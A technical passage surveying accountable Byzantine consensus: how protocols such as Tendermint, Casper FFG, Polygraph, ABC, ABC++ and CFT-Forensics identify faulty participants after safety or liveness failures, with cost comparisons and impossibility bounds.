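### Algorand and missing votes

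In PBFT and HotStuff, a participant needs signed evidence before it can abandon a value. Algorand assumes that messages arrive within a known time, so a participant can also change its vote because it has received too few messages. In the relevant part of the protocol, participants vote 0 to accept a proposed value or 1 to reject it in favour of a default. A participant can stop and decide 0 if it receives votes for 0 that make up more than two-thirds of the total. At certain steps, it switches to 1 if it receives fewer votes for 0 than that.

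Suppose the group has three roughly equal parts, P, Q and R, and R is faulty. Everyone starts with 0. R sends its votes to P but not to Q. P receives enough votes to decide 0, but Q receives too few and switches to 1, as the rules require. R also switches to 1, pretending that it received nothing from Q. Q and R together have more than two-thirds of the votes, so Q decides 1.

Afterwards, members of Q say that R sent them nothing, and members of R say the same about Q. If Q had been faulty and R correct, the records would be identical. Each signed vote could have come from a correct participant, so nobody can be convicted. The culprits broke safety by omission, which is possible only because the protocol treats a missing message as information.

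The argument for this result also works without the random committees, but the committees create a separate difficulty. Sheng, Wang and colleagues demonstrated it in *Player-Replaceability and Forensic Support are Two Sides of the Same (Crypto) Coin* by adding similar committees to HotStuff. In a large network, few participants serve on more than one committee. The quorum that committed X and the one that later voted for Y will probably have no members in common, so nobody will have contradicted themselves. A member who voted for Y can claim that it had not heard about X.

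Their solution is a new protocol that requires participants to collect messages from two-thirds of the expected committee before entering the next round. These messages form a transition certificate, which removes that excuse. If fewer than about two-thirds of all participants are faulty, an investigator can then convict a number of participants equal to at least a third of the expected committee size.

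### Why a bare majority leaves only one culprit

When message delays have a known bound, a group of 2t + 1 participants can tolerate t faults. No protocol for such a group can guarantee that it will identify more than one culprit.

A protocol designed to tolerate one faulty participant among A, B and C must let A and C decide without B, in case B has crashed, and let B and C decide without A for the same reason. Suppose that B and C are both faulty. C runs the protocol with A as though B had crashed, and A decides X. C also runs it with B as though A had crashed, and they produce a decision on Y.

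C is provably guilty because it signed messages in both runs. A's and B's records each show no messages from the other. The records would be the same if A and C were faulty and B were correct, so even an investigator with the records of all three can convict only C.

Sheng and colleagues proved a general limit based on the same argument. A protocol that tolerates t faults among n participants can guarantee identifying at most n − 2t culprits. With 100 participants, the limit is 34 culprits for a protocol that tolerates 33 faults, 20 for one that tolerates 40, and 2 for one that tolerates 49.

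Therefore, for each additional silent participant that a group can work without, it can prove the guilt of two fewer culprits. Adding information to the votes solves the problem in HotStuff but does not help here, because the limit applies to every protocol.

### Tendermint and the amnesia attack

Tendermint has secured the Cosmos Hub, a large blockchain, since 2019, and many other chains run its current software, CometBFT. Its voting works much like PBFT's. Participants first sign prevotes. If a participant sees prevotes for a value from more than two-thirds of the group, it locks on that value and signs a precommit. The value is decided when more than two-thirds precommit to it. On real chains, these thresholds are measured in voting power, which depends on each participant's deposit.

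In Tendermint, participants relay votes to one another rather than sending them to a leader who collects them. When a round fails, the next proposer suggests a value without first asking the others for their locks. Recovery therefore takes little communication, but it also means that Tendermint, like HotStuff, has no status certificate.

A participant with a lock may prevote for a different value only if it sees enough prevotes for that value from a round no older than its lock. In an example from Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, a participant that locked on value A in round 3 may support value B because of prevotes from round 5, but not because of prevotes from round 2. In an amnesia attack, participants behave as though they had forgotten their locks. If participants C and D precommit X in round 1 and then prevote and precommit Y in round 2, they can help participant A decide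 X and participant B decide Y without signing two conflicting votes in the same round.

The signed votes alone do not prove this attack, because a vote for B does not show which earlier prevotes justified it. Investigators have to collect the votes that correct participants saw and match each one to the lock or prevotes that should have justified it.

Widder's *Accountability and Incentives for Consensus*, a proposal for the Starknet blockchain, lists the ways participants can break Tendermint's rules. Besides double voting and amnesia, it lists making two different proposals in one round and proposing out of turn.

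Widder reports that researchers used two formal verification tools, Ivy and Apalache, to establish which violations can cause a disagreement. If between one-third and two-thirds of participants are faulty, every successful attack on agreement involves either double voting or amnesia, so investigators need only two kinds of evidence. This range matters most for accountability. Above two-thirds, the faulty participants control the system.

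| Violation | Can it cause a disagreement? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Double voting | Yes | CometBFT records the two votes, and the culprit can lose part of its deposit |
| Amnesia | Yes | CometBFT records no evidence, and Tendermint imposes no penalty |
| Two proposals in one round | Only with double voting as well | Widder advises against collecting evidence |
| Proposing out of turn | No, because correct participants ignore the proposal | Widder advises against collecting evidence |

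Current deployments therefore punish only one of the two attacks that can split the chain. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi confirm in their 2026 survey that the other, amnesia, still goes unpunished. A coalition large enough to split the chain can choose amnesia, which leaves no automatic proof.

The penalty for double voting may fall on careless operators more often than on attackers. According to Widder, attacks are rare, but double votes occur on working chains because of configuration mistakes. Many operators keep copies of their signing key on several machines so that a backup can take over after a failure, and a badly configured backup may sign alongside the original. Widder still supports mild penalties for such mistakes, since repeated double votes by several large participants could eventually cause a disagreement.

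Widder and colleagues at Informal Systems have also developed a change that would make amnesia provable. It adds one round number to each vote, much as the strongest HotStuff variant does, and needs no extra steps. It produces evidence only after two conflicting decisions exist, so operators could not use it to detect faulty equipment beforehand.

### Why more than 2t faults can endanger correct participants

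Most of these results hold only up to 2t faults, because more than 2t faulty participants can produce valid certificates without any correct participant's help. Gong, Camilo and colleagues (2025), in *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR*, describe this as the power to write arbitrary history, and warn that Sheng and colleagues' method may then implicate correct participants.

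A group of seven with t = 2 shows how this can happen in PBFT. Quorums have five members. Participants 1 and 2 are correct, and the other five are faulty. Participant 1 decides X in an early round, and participant 2 decides Y in a later one. The faulty members let them see only these two commit certificates:

| Value | Signers of the commit certificate |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |
| Y | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |

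Participants 5, 6 and 7 signed both certificates and are guilty, but the same certificates could exist if participants 1 to 5 were faulty and 6 and 7 were correct. Those five could have created a prepare certificate for Y in a round between the two decisions, and the rules would have allowed 6 and 7 to switch from X to Y when they saw it. Participant 5 could likewise be innocent if 6 were faulty instead.

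With at most 2t faults, some correct participant would have kept the status certificate that settles the question, but here no correct participant received it. An investigator may never name anyone if they wait for it, and may convict correct participants if they rely on the two commit certificates instead. Sheng and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee even one sound conviction in signed PBFT when 2t + 1 participants are faulty.

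LibraBFT avoids this limit because its participants cannot decide without the blocks that contain the earlier certificates. Gong and colleagues apply a similar idea to Tendermint and HotStuff. Each participant numbers the certificates it relies on, and the others accept a certificate only after they have received that participant's earlier ones. Correct participants then always hold enough of the history to identify at least t + 1 culprits, even if all but two participants are faulty. The change adds almost no traffic to Tendermint, where everyone already sends votes to everyone else, but in HotStuff it multiplies traffic roughly by the number of participants.

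## Protocols and add-ons designed to expose culprits

PBFT, HotStuff and Tendermint were designed for safety and liveness, so an investigator can use only the evidence that their votes happen to contain. Other researchers have designed protocols to provide evidence of misbehavior, or add-ons that make existing protocols accountable.

### Casper FFG's two voting rules

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) describes an overlay for a blockchain that already produces blocks but may split into branches. Participants lock up deposits and vote on which branch is final, with each vote weighted by the voter's deposit. They vote only on checkpoints, which are blocks at regular intervals (every hundredth block in the original design). A checkpoint's height is its position among the checkpoints on its branch.

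Each vote names two checkpoints, a source and a later target that descends from it. When participants with at least two-thirds of the deposits sign the same source and target, their votes form a link. The first checkpoint is justified from the start, and any other becomes justified when a link reaches it from a justified checkpoint. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a link connects it to a checkpoint at the next height.

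Two rules limit what a participant may sign:

1. It must not sign two different votes whose targets have the same height.
2. It must not sign a vote that spans another of its votes, meaning that one vote has both a lower source and a higher target than the other.

If two conflicting checkpoints become final, participants with at least a third of the deposits must have broken one of these rules. To prove this, suppose checkpoints P and Q are both final, neither descends from the other, and P is no higher than Q. Because P is final, a link connects it to a checkpoint P′ at the next height. A chain of links also runs from the first checkpoint to Q. Neither P nor P′ can be on that chain, since Q would then descend from P.

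If the chain to Q includes a checkpoint at the same height as P or P′, then two different checkpoints at that height each have a link leading to them. Voters with two-thirds of the deposits signed each link, so voters with at least one-third of the deposits signed both and broke the first rule.

Otherwise the chain skips both heights. It starts below P and ends above P′, so one of its links must pass over both. For example, if P is at height 3 and P′ is at height 4, the chain might contain a link from height 2 to height 5. That link spans the one from P to P′. Voters with at least a third of the deposits signed both links, which broke the second rule.

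The second rule deals with the amnesia attack that goes unpunished in Tendermint. A Casper vote always names its source, so a participant that abandons a finalised checkpoint leaves two signed votes that together break the rule. Anyone who sees both votes can prove the participant's guilt without asking correct participants for their records, however many participants are faulty. Ethereum has adopted both rules and penalises participants who break them.

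Casper FFG has a weaker liveness guarantee. Participants can always cast new votes without breaking a rule, as long as the underlying blockchain keeps producing blocks. But as Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli point out in *Polygraph*, this does not guarantee that they will ever reach a decision.

### Polygraph: a justification with every estimate

Polygraph guarantees a decision once the network stabilizes, as long as fewer than a third of the participants are faulty. If correct participants disagree, each of them eventually obtains proof against at least t + 1 culprits. Polygraph adds signatures and attachments to DBFT, the consensus protocol of the Red Belly Blockchain. In Polygraph's basic form, participants choose between 0 and 1.

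Each participant has an estimate of the outcome, which it may revise every round. A round has three steps:

1. Participants broadcast their estimates. A participant accepts a value after receiving it from 2t + 1 others or more, counting itself.
2. Each participant signs and broadcasts an echo, which lists the values it has accepted. A coordinator, who changes every round, can suggest a single value to echo.
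3. Each participant waits for n − t suitable echoes. If they all contain only one value, it adopts that value, and it also decides the value if this is the round's favoured one (1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds). If the echoes contain both values, it adopts the favoured one.

To make this accountable, Polygraph requires a justification with each estimate after the first round, except an estimate of 1 in round 2. A justification consists of n − t signed echoes that contain only the estimated value. Participants discard estimates that lack a required justification. A participant that decides also broadcasts a certificate containing the n − t echoes that support its decision.

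Suppose C and D are the faulty members of the four-participant group. In round 3, A receives echoes for 1 from A, C and D, and decides 1. B receives echoes for 0 from B, C and D. It adopts 0 but cannot decide it, because 0 is not the favoured value in an odd round. B decides 0 in round 4, after accepting estimates of 0 that had to include three signed echoes for 0 from round 3. A's certificate contains three echoes for 1 from the same round. Both sets include echoes signed by C and D, so together they prove that C and D misbehaved.

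The proof also works if B decides later. To avoid deciding 1 in round 5, B must have accepted 0 in that round. A participant may adopt 0, the favoured value in round 4, without n − t matching echoes, so it must pass on an older justification for 0, which again dates from round 3. Participants therefore receive the evidence within two rounds and never have to search a long history for it.

Attaching recent messages does not make PBFT, HotStuff or Tendermint accountable in this sense. Civit and colleagues proved that culprits in these protocols can still escape identification even if each new leader's messages carry justifications from almost t earlier rounds. Several faulty leaders in a row can separate the crucial lock reports from the eventual decision and then withhold those reports. Longer attachments might solve the problem, but traffic would grow at least as fast as the fifth power of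 the group's size.

Polygraph's traffic is O(n⁴), where n is the number of participants. Once the network has settled, a decision may take on the order of n rounds, each with about n² messages, and each message may carry a justification with about n signatures. DBFT without accountability needs O(n³). A version of Polygraph for arbitrary values runs one yes-or-no decision for each participant's proposal and combines the messages from these decisions to keep the total at O(n⁴).

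Civit and colleagues measured how accountability affects throughput by running the Red Belly Blockchain with and without Polygraph on machines in Europe and the United States. Polygraph reduced throughput by 10% with 20 machines and by 40% with 80, although the 80 machines still processed more than 10,000 transactions per second. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the extra signatures and to the modest machines they used.

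Evidence provably cannot always arrive in time to prevent the damage. If a protocol reaches agreement with fewer than n/3 faults, no procedure can guarantee that a participant can identify even one culprit before making a conflicting decision. Waiting for complete evidence before deciding does not help, because the protocol would then fail to reach decisions in ordinary conditions.

### ABC: one extra round around any protocol

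Polygraph's justifications depend on the details of DBFT. The ABC transformation, which Civit, Gilbert and colleagues describe in *As easy as ABC*, works with any agreement protocol for networks without a dependable delay bound. It leaves the original protocol unchanged and adds a confirmation step:

1. The participants run the original protocol. Each treats the result, v, as provisional.
2. Each participant signs v and sends the signed message to everyone.
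3. A participant waits until it has matching messages from n − t participants, and only then decides v.
4. It broadcasts those n − t messages as a certificate.

If at most t participants are faulty, the original protocol gives every correct participant the same result. At least n − t of them sign it, so everyone can decide.

If two correct participants decide differently, each has a certificate signed by n − t participants. The two sets of signers overlap in at least n − 2t participants, or t + 1 in a group of 3t + 1, and everyone who signed both is guilty. This holds however many participants are faulty.

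This is simpler than searching through old rounds, as an investigator had to do to convict C and D in the PBFT example. With ABC, A needs signed confirmations of X from C and D before it can act on X, and B needs their signed confirmations of Y before it can act on Y. However C and D caused the original protocol to fail, they cannot produce two final decisions without contradicting themselves in the confirmation step.

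C and D could also withhold their confirmations. A would then have provisionally decided X and B would have provisionally decided Y, but neither could collect three matching signatures. Nobody could spend the coin twice, but the group would stop. ABC would produce no proof against anyone, because it guarantees proof only when correct participants decide differently.

If every participant broadcast a certificate with n − t separate signatures, traffic would grow with the cube of the group's size. ABC avoids this in normal operation by having each confirmation carry both an ordinary signature and a share of a threshold signature. Participants first exchange short certificates, which merge the shares into one signature. Short certificates do not identify their signers, but two conflicting ones show that something has gone wrong. When that happens, participants that have decided broadcast full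 certificates containing the ordinary signatures, which identify the culprits.

ABC therefore adds O(n²) traffic in normal operation. After a disagreement, correct participants may exchange O(n³) signed confirmations, and Civit and colleagues proved that no accountable protocol can do better in the worst case when t grows in proportion to n. The added traffic matters most for protocols such as HotStuff, whose traffic in good conditions grows only in proportion to n. Adding ABC makes it quadratic, because every participant must send a message to every other participant for each decision.

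### Checking the arguments by computer

Flaws in a procedure for identifying culprits can easily go unnoticed. HotStuff's original voting rule, for example, could have led investigators to convict a correct participant. Machine-checked proofs reduce this risk. Palmskog, Gligoric and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Casper in the Coq Proof Assistant*, used a computer to check the proof that conflicting final checkpoints expose voters with at least a third of the deposits.

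ABC is well suited to formal verification because its accountability depends on one short step. *Compositional Verification of Composite Byzantine Protocols* (Zhao, Pîrlea and colleagues, 2024) formally verifies it. *Formal Verification of Blockchain Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Tholoniat and Gramoli, 2019) verifies DBFT, the protocol underlying Polygraph, but the result concerns agreement and does not cover the proofs of guilt that Polygraph adds.

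### ABC++: confirmation by a committee

In ABC's confirmation step, 100 participants send each other 9,900 messages. A million participants, roughly the number of validators on Ethereum, would send about a trillion. *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2025; IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) reduces this traffic with ABC++. The protocol divides the work between a ratifier, which produces the evidence, and a propagator, which ensures that conflicting pieces of evidence are brought together.

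In the ratifier, only a random committee signs the provisional result. Each participant uses its secret key to draw a lot privately. Nobody else can predict the outcome, but a winner can prove that it won. Each participant wins with probability λ/n, where λ is the intended committee size. Committee members send their signatures to everyone, and a participant decides after receiving about 2λ/3 matching ones. Two conflicting certificates have about λ/3 signers in common.

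The ratifier avoids the problem that random committees caused in HotStuff. Any two conflicting certificates for the same decision come from the same committee in the same step, so their signers must overlap.

The certificates still have to reach a participant who can compare them. In ABC, everyone sends a certificate to everyone else, while in the propagator, each participant sends its certificate to a random selection of others. Each recipient forwards the first valid certificate it receives to another random selection and ignores further certificates for the same value. Normally, every certificate supports the same value, so each participant forwards only one. A participant that receives a certificate for a different value sends the conflicting pair to everyone.

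An attacker might try to overwhelm this process with fake certificates, each signed by a different set of faulty participants who were never on the committee. These certificates would conflict but have no signers in common, so they would generate traffic without exposing anybody. ABC++ therefore requires each certificate to include proof that its signers were drawn for the committee.

#### An attacker who needs time to strike

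An adaptive adversary, which chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running, could defeat simpler ways of spreading the evidence. Suppose every participant sent its certificate to a small committee of monitors. The adversary could let one certificate arrive, corrupt all the monitors, and only then let a conflicting certificate reach them, so no correct monitor would see both.

Random forwarding makes it harder to stop a certificate from spreading, but an attacker who could corrupt every recipient instantly could still do so. Civit and colleagues therefore assume a delayed-adaptive adversary. When one correct participant sends a message to another, the attacker cannot corrupt the recipient until the recipient has received the message and had a chance to forward it. ABC does not need this assumption. ABC++ relies on it to spread the evidence, but its ratifier produces the evidence even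 if the attacker can corrupt participants without this delay.

The propagator also needs a fixed share of the group to remain correct, though it can be as small as 1%. With the ratifier, if two correct participants decide differently, their certificates contain the proof no matter how many others are faulty, provided that an investigator can obtain both certificates.

#### What it costs and what it loses

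ABC++ adds one round before a decision. Spreading the evidence takes place afterwards and does not delay it. The designer can choose how fast participants learn of a disagreement:

| Setting | Messages per participant | Rounds from disagreement to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Less traffic | O(λ) | O(log(n/λ)) |
| Faster detection | O(√(nλ)) | 2 |

In both settings, the total grows more slowly than n² if the committee size stays fixed. The saving matters only in large groups, because in a group of 100, a committee big enough to be reliable would include everyone.

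Civit and colleagues give an example with an intended committee of 1,582 and certificates of 1,000 signatures. They assume that 80% of participants are correct in normal conditions. The chance that the committee has too few correct members to reach a decision is below one in a trillion, and so is the chance that two certificates overlap too little. Random selection can give faulty participants more than their share of seats, so ABC++ tolerates somewhat fewer faults than the usual one-third.

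On a 2021 laptop, checking a certificate with 1,000 signers took about 49 milliseconds. Combining the signatures took 45 milliseconds when the program checked an extra, quick-to-verify signature on each message, and 647 milliseconds when it fully checked every message separately. These times exclude network communication. The proofs of committee membership add about 52 kilobytes to each certificate, though a newer lottery scheme can compress them to about 80 bytes.

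The main drawback of ABC++ is that it guarantees proof against fewer culprits than ABC. In the example, the committee could by chance be up to 20% larger than intended, with about 1,898 members. Two sets of 1,000 signers from a committee of that size share at least 101 members, so ABC++ guarantees proof against 101 participants whether the group has ten thousand members or a million. With a million participants and the usual threshold of one-third, ABC would identify at least 333,334.

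This matters if the group wants to remove or punish the attackers. An attacker needs hundreds of thousands of identities to split a group of a million, but after the split the group may have proof against only about 0.01% of its members. The attacker's other identities may have broken the rules of the original protocol, but they did not have to sign anything in the confirmation step.

### Making other kinds of protocol accountable

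ABC and ABC++ work for tasks in which all correct participants should end up with the same value. Other tasks allow different outputs. In k-set agreement, for example, participants may choose up to k values between them, so two different outputs do not prove that anything went wrong.

Civit and colleagues offer a more general method in *Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks*. Evasion, or sending an unjustified message, is harder to prove than equivocation, so their transformation makes evasion harmless and leaves equivocation as the only way to break safety.

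One approach begins with an imaginary referee who relays every message. A participant must show the referee everything it has received. The referee runs the participant's program on those inputs and relays the message only if the program would have sent it. If a participant sends an unjustified message, the referee ignores it from then on, so it appears to everyone else to have crashed.

In the actual transformation, participants check one another instead of relying on a referee. Each participant numbers its messages and broadcasts them to the whole group, even those meant for a single recipient. With each message, it includes everything it has received since its last one. The others replay the sender's program and act on a message only after verifying all the messages it depends on. An unjustified message therefore has no effect, even if almost everyone is faulty.

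A faulty participant can still send two parts of the group different messages with the same number, and each part may find its version consistent with the rules. But a correct participant never uses a number twice, so anyone who has both signed messages can prove the fault. Safety is lost only if at least t + 1 participants commit commission faults, and since evasion has no effect here, at least t + 1 must have equivocated.

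This generality adds overhead, as the transformation can multiply traffic by O(n²) and triples message delays. Every participant must also store and replay the conduct of all the others, which rules out protocols that depend on keeping messages private. The transformation works best for deterministic programs, although Civit and colleagues extend it to some randomised ones.

The ABC++ paper describes an improved version. Most of the extra traffic comes from the broadcast that carries each message, and ABC++ can make a committee-based broadcast that uses less traffic accountable. With that broadcast, the multiplying factor grows more slowly than n². The improved version also inherits the assumption that an attacker needs time to corrupt a participant.

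### Raft and other protocols that tolerate only crashes

Many companies and public bodies run consensus among machines they trust, often using Raft or Paxos. These protocols need only 2t + 1 participants to survive t crashes, but a single Byzantine participant can break their safety. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds enough evidence to such protocols to identify a culprit afterwards, without replacing them.

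Suppose a system has three participants, any two of which form a majority, and that A and B are correct but C is faulty. If C is the leader, it can attack by sending entry X to A and entry Y to B for the same position in the log. Each entry then has the support of two participants, so A and B commit different entries.

C can also attack as a voter. Suppose A, the leader, commits X with C's support, but B has not received X. B then stands for election as the next leader. C should refuse to vote for B, because B's log is older than C's. If C votes for B anyway, B wins and can commit Y in the log position where A has X.

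CFT-Forensics counters both attacks with signatures. The leader signs each new entry together with a hash of the log before it. Participants who store an entry sign a commitment certificate, and those who elect a leader sign a leader certificate, which records how recent the winner's log was. An auditor can later collect these records from the participants and look for the first position where two correct logs differ.

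If both entries come from the same leader's term, the leader's two signatures prove its guilt. If they come from different terms, the auditor looks for a participant who signed for the first entry and then helped elect a leader whose log was too old to contain it. In the second attack, C signed both the commitment certificate for X and the leader certificate for B. The auditor may also find that a participant signed an entry from an earlier term after moving to a later one, or voted for two leaders in the same term.

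Tang and colleagues' protocol guarantees that at least one culprit will be identified, and no protocol can guarantee more for a group of 2t + 1 participants.

They tested the method by adding it to a widely used version of Raft and then to OpenCBDC, an open-source system for a central bank's digital currency.

| Test | Change in throughput | Change in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Raft on four machines, 256-byte messages | −12.2% | +46% (44 ms) |
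| OpenCBDC, two-phase-commit design | −2.2% | +14.5% (326 ms) |
| OpenCBDC, atomizer design | −2.6% | +8.7% (3,250 ms) |

The first test compares the highest throughput each version reached. The loss is smaller in OpenCBDC because consensus is only part of the system's work. PeerReview could also make Raft accountable, but it records every message. Tang and colleagues calculate that it adds 388 bytes of communication each time a leader sends new entries to a follower and receives a reply, compared with 162 for CFT-Forensics. Its records also keep growing with the log, while CFT-Forensics adds almost nothing to long-term storage if elections are rare.

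### Costs and coverage compared

Disagreement requires at least two correct participants, so no design needs to cover more than n − 2 faulty participants. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the culprit counts are for a group of 3t + 1 participants.

| Design | Cost | Faults covered | Culprits named, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper FFG | Votes from the whole group on each checkpoint | Up to n − 2 | Holders of one-third of the deposits |
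| Polygraph | O(n⁴) traffic, compared with O(n³) for DBFT | Up to n − 2 | t + 1 |
| ABC | One more round before a decision and O(n²) more traffic; O(n³) messages after a disagreement | Up to n − 2 | t + 1 |
| ABC++ | One more round before a decision; added traffic grows more slowly than n² | Up to n − 2 if an investigator collects the certificates; otherwise a fixed share must stay correct | About one-third of the committee, or 101 in the example |
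| General transformation | Up to O(n²) times the traffic and three times the delay; less traffic in the improved version | Up to n − 2 | t + 1 in the original version |
| CFT-Forensics | 2–12% less throughput and 9–46% more latency in tests | Up to n − 2 | 1, in a group of 2t + 1 |

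## Faults that leave no proof: silence, delay and absent participants

Polygraph, ABC and similar protocols produce proof of misbehavior only when participants have signed conflicting statements. An attacker with enough votes can therefore halt a payment system by withholding them, or block one customer's payment by withholding votes from every entry that contains it, without leaving such proof.

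### Why a missing vote convicts nobody

When a participant's vote is missing, the other participants can suspect it but cannot prove that it is faulty, because the vote may still be on its way. Under partial synchrony, they cannot rule this out, however long they wait.

It is also hard to tell when a protocol has stalled. Ordinary liveness requires only that a valid transaction be confirmed eventually, so nobody can ever show that a protocol has violated it. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Neu, Roughgarden and Zanolini, 2025) replaces "eventually" with a deadline. Under its definition, a liveness violation occurs when more than t correct participants have not confirmed a transaction by the deadline, although every correct participant received it at the start. Up to t correct participants can miss the deadline without causing a violation, because they will catch up once messages reach them.

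### Limiting how often the network may fail

A deadline is useful only if the network works some of the time. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden therefore introduce x-partial-synchrony, which divides time into periods of equal length. A period is good if every message sent in it arrives within a known delay, Δ, and bad otherwise. In any window of a known number of periods, at most a share x may be bad. The model ranges from an always reliable network at x = 0 to ordinary partial synchrony at x = 1.

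The paper describes the model as plausible with Δ measured in seconds, periods in tens of seconds, windows in tens of hours and x in tens of percent, because internet outages rarely last longer than a few hours.

This assumption makes the evidence weaker than a proof of equivocation, in which two conflicting signatures prove guilt regardless of network conditions. A certificate of guilt for a stall resembles the agreement of a majority of eyewitnesses, and is reliable only if the network stayed within the limit x and at most f_max participants were faulty.

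### From missing votes to a certificate of guilt

The protocol is a version of Tendermint with an extra vote and slower rounds. It works as follows:

1. Late in each round, a participant signs a "live" vote if the group has confirmed every transaction the participant knew of when the round began.
2. Participants continually sign and broadcast records of the messages they have received, with arrival times.
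3. If no round in the window gained live votes from more than two-thirds of the group, participants suspect a stall and examine the records. A record blames a participant that owed a vote and did not send it.
4. A fixed rule combines the blame from the whole window into a list of culprits.
5. Participants sign accusations against the culprits. Accusations from more than half of the group form a certificate of guilt.

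Participants rebroadcast every message they receive, which helps them work out which votes others should have sent. During a good period, if A has a message, everyone will have it within Δ, and if A does not have it, no correct participant had it Δ earlier. A can therefore work out whether D received the leader's proposal in time and whether D might have held a lock that excused it from voting. These inferences need extra time, so most steps wait for 2Δ or 3Δ and a round lasts 12Δ.

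In a good period, correct participants never blame each other. If a round in that period has a correct leader but still makes no progress, all correct participants blame the same set of culprits, who make up at least a third of the group. A faulty leader could stop a round from making progress without exposing its accomplices, so each period contains several rounds with randomly chosen leaders, and almost every period has at least one correct leader.

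This example uses a group of seven, with t = 2 and quorums of five, because the four-participant group is too small to illustrate the rule. One silent member cannot stop a group of four, and two are already half of it. In the group of seven, participants 5, 6 and 7 are faulty. The window has ten periods, of which at most four may be bad. In the six good periods, 5, 6 and 7 withhold their votes, and the four correct participants blame them. In the four bad periods, the network delays participant 4's votes, and everyone else blames 4.

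| Participant | Good periods in which a majority blames it | Bad periods in which a majority blames it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (correct) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 6 and 7 (faulty) | 6 each | 0 | 6 each |

Under the rule, a participant is convicted if a majority blames it in more than four of the ten periods. Participant 4 is not convicted, because a majority can blame a correct participant only in a bad period.

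#### Culprits who take turns

In a larger group, culprits can avoid conviction by taking turns staying silent. Suppose 45 of 100 participants are faulty. Only 34 need to be silent at any time to stop the group, so each faulty participant can vote normally in about a quarter of the periods. If 51% of periods are good, a majority may blame the average culprit in only about 39% of all periods, which is too few to convict it.

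Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden solve this by discarding suspicious periods before counting. In a simplified version of their rule for 100 participants, a period remains only if majorities blamed at least 34 participants in it. Its list of blamed participants must also share at least 17 names with the lists from at least half of the periods.

Every good period passes, because its list names at least 34 of at most 49 culprits, and any two such lists share at least 19 names. A bad period can pass only if its list shares at least 17 names with a good period's list. Everyone on a good period's list is guilty, so a bad list that passes names at least 17 culprits. If more than half of the periods are good, the lists that pass therefore name more than 25 culprits each on average. Since there are at most 49 culprits, at least one of them must appear on more than half of these lists. No correct participant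 can appear on that many, because most of the lists come from good periods and name only culprits.

### The bounds on stalls

The full rule works for any x below one-half and any f_max below n/2. It can come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing the following number of culprits, where the brackets mean rounding down:

f_max − ⌊(1 + x)(f_max − n/3) / (1 − x)⌋

For 100 participants, this gives:

| Share of bad periods, x | Culprits named if up to 40 may be faulty | Culprits named if up to 49 may be faulty |
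|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 34 |
| 20% | 30 | 26 |
| 40% | 25 | 13 |

With 100 participants, no protocol with the usual one-third threshold can guarantee identifying more than 34 culprits, because 34 silent participants can cause a stall while any other culprits follow the rules. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden also prove a lower ceiling for PBFT-type protocols, which their own protocol reaches exactly when x is one-third. They conjecture that this ceiling applies to all protocols.

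Both limits of one-half are unavoidable for a protocol that is safe under partial synchrony and tolerates as many faults as possible. To see why half of the group cannot be faulty, suppose that C and D crash in a group of four on a perfect network, and that A and B can then produce a certificate against C. If A and B were faulty instead, they could ignore C and D, sign the same statements and convict C, although C is innocent.

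The limit on x follows from a similar argument. In the group of seven, suppose that 4, 5 and 6 appear to be cut off during the first half of the window, and 1, 2 and 3 during the second half. Nobody can assemble five votes in either half. Two explanations fit:

- Participants 4, 5 and 6 are faulty. They pretended to be cut off in the first half, and the network really failed in the second.
- Participants 1, 2 and 3 are faulty. The network really failed in the first half, and they pretended to be cut off in the second.

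The messages and their arrival times are the same in both cases, and the network is bad exactly half of the time. Any certificate against one suspect would therefore also count as proof in the other case, where that suspect is innocent.

Accountability for stalls is thus much narrower than accountability for disagreements, which can work under partial synchrony with all but two participants faulty. It also slows the protocol, because this version always waits for its fixed delays, whereas ordinary Tendermint moves on as soon as enough votes arrive. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi also found that correct participants withhold their live votes when more transactions are waiting than fit in a block, so a persistent backlog looks like a stall even though the chain is making progress. They suggest that participants withhold the vote only when a transaction has passed its own deadline.

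### Silence towards selected participants

A culprit can also vote normally with some participants and ignore others. In the *Accountable Liveness* protocol, participants forward votes to one another, which repairs the damage but does not identify who caused it. In *Vigil*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked when a group can identify such a culprit.

If C complains to A that D never sends it anything, A cannot tell whether C or D is at fault, even on a perfect network. If B makes the same complaint and at most one of the four participants is faulty, B and C cannot both be lying, so D must be guilty. In general, when at most t participants can be faulty, a lone culprit can ignore up to t correct participants without risk, and a protocol can guarantee to catch it only if the culprit ignores at least t + 1.

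Vigil, another variant of Tendermint, can reach this limit. After each vote, every participant broadcasts a signed list of the votes it received. Two participants count as connected only if each confirms hearing from the other, and a participant that is challenged must produce the votes it claims to have received. Each participant then removes those with too few connections, repeats this until everyone remaining has enough, and accuses those it removed. A conviction requires accusations from more than half of the group. In a test with 31 participants, 12 of them faulty, Vigil was set to tolerate silence towards 15 others. It convicted nobody when each faulty participant ignored 15 correct ones, and it convicted all 12 when each ignored 16.

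The majority requirement matters because real networks lose messages. When 2% of messages were lost, 91.2% of correct participants were falsely accused under a rule that needed only t + 1 accusers, compared with 0.002% under the majority rule.

Cheng and colleagues combine accusations from many rounds into certificates that would convince an outsider. These certificates again depend on an assumed limit on bad periods. In a test with 46 participants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo, the method convicted no correct participants when at most 18 were faulty. With 20 faulty, the most the settings allowed, it convicted one correct participant when the faulty participants took turns and seven when they were chosen at random. Network failures had affected more rounds than the settings assumed. An operator who confiscates deposits on this kind of evidence therefore needs a generous safety margin.

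Culprits who stay below the limit can still force the other participants to forward the missing votes, which can take up to about n³/27 messages in every round. They can do this indefinitely without being convicted.

### When participants may be offline

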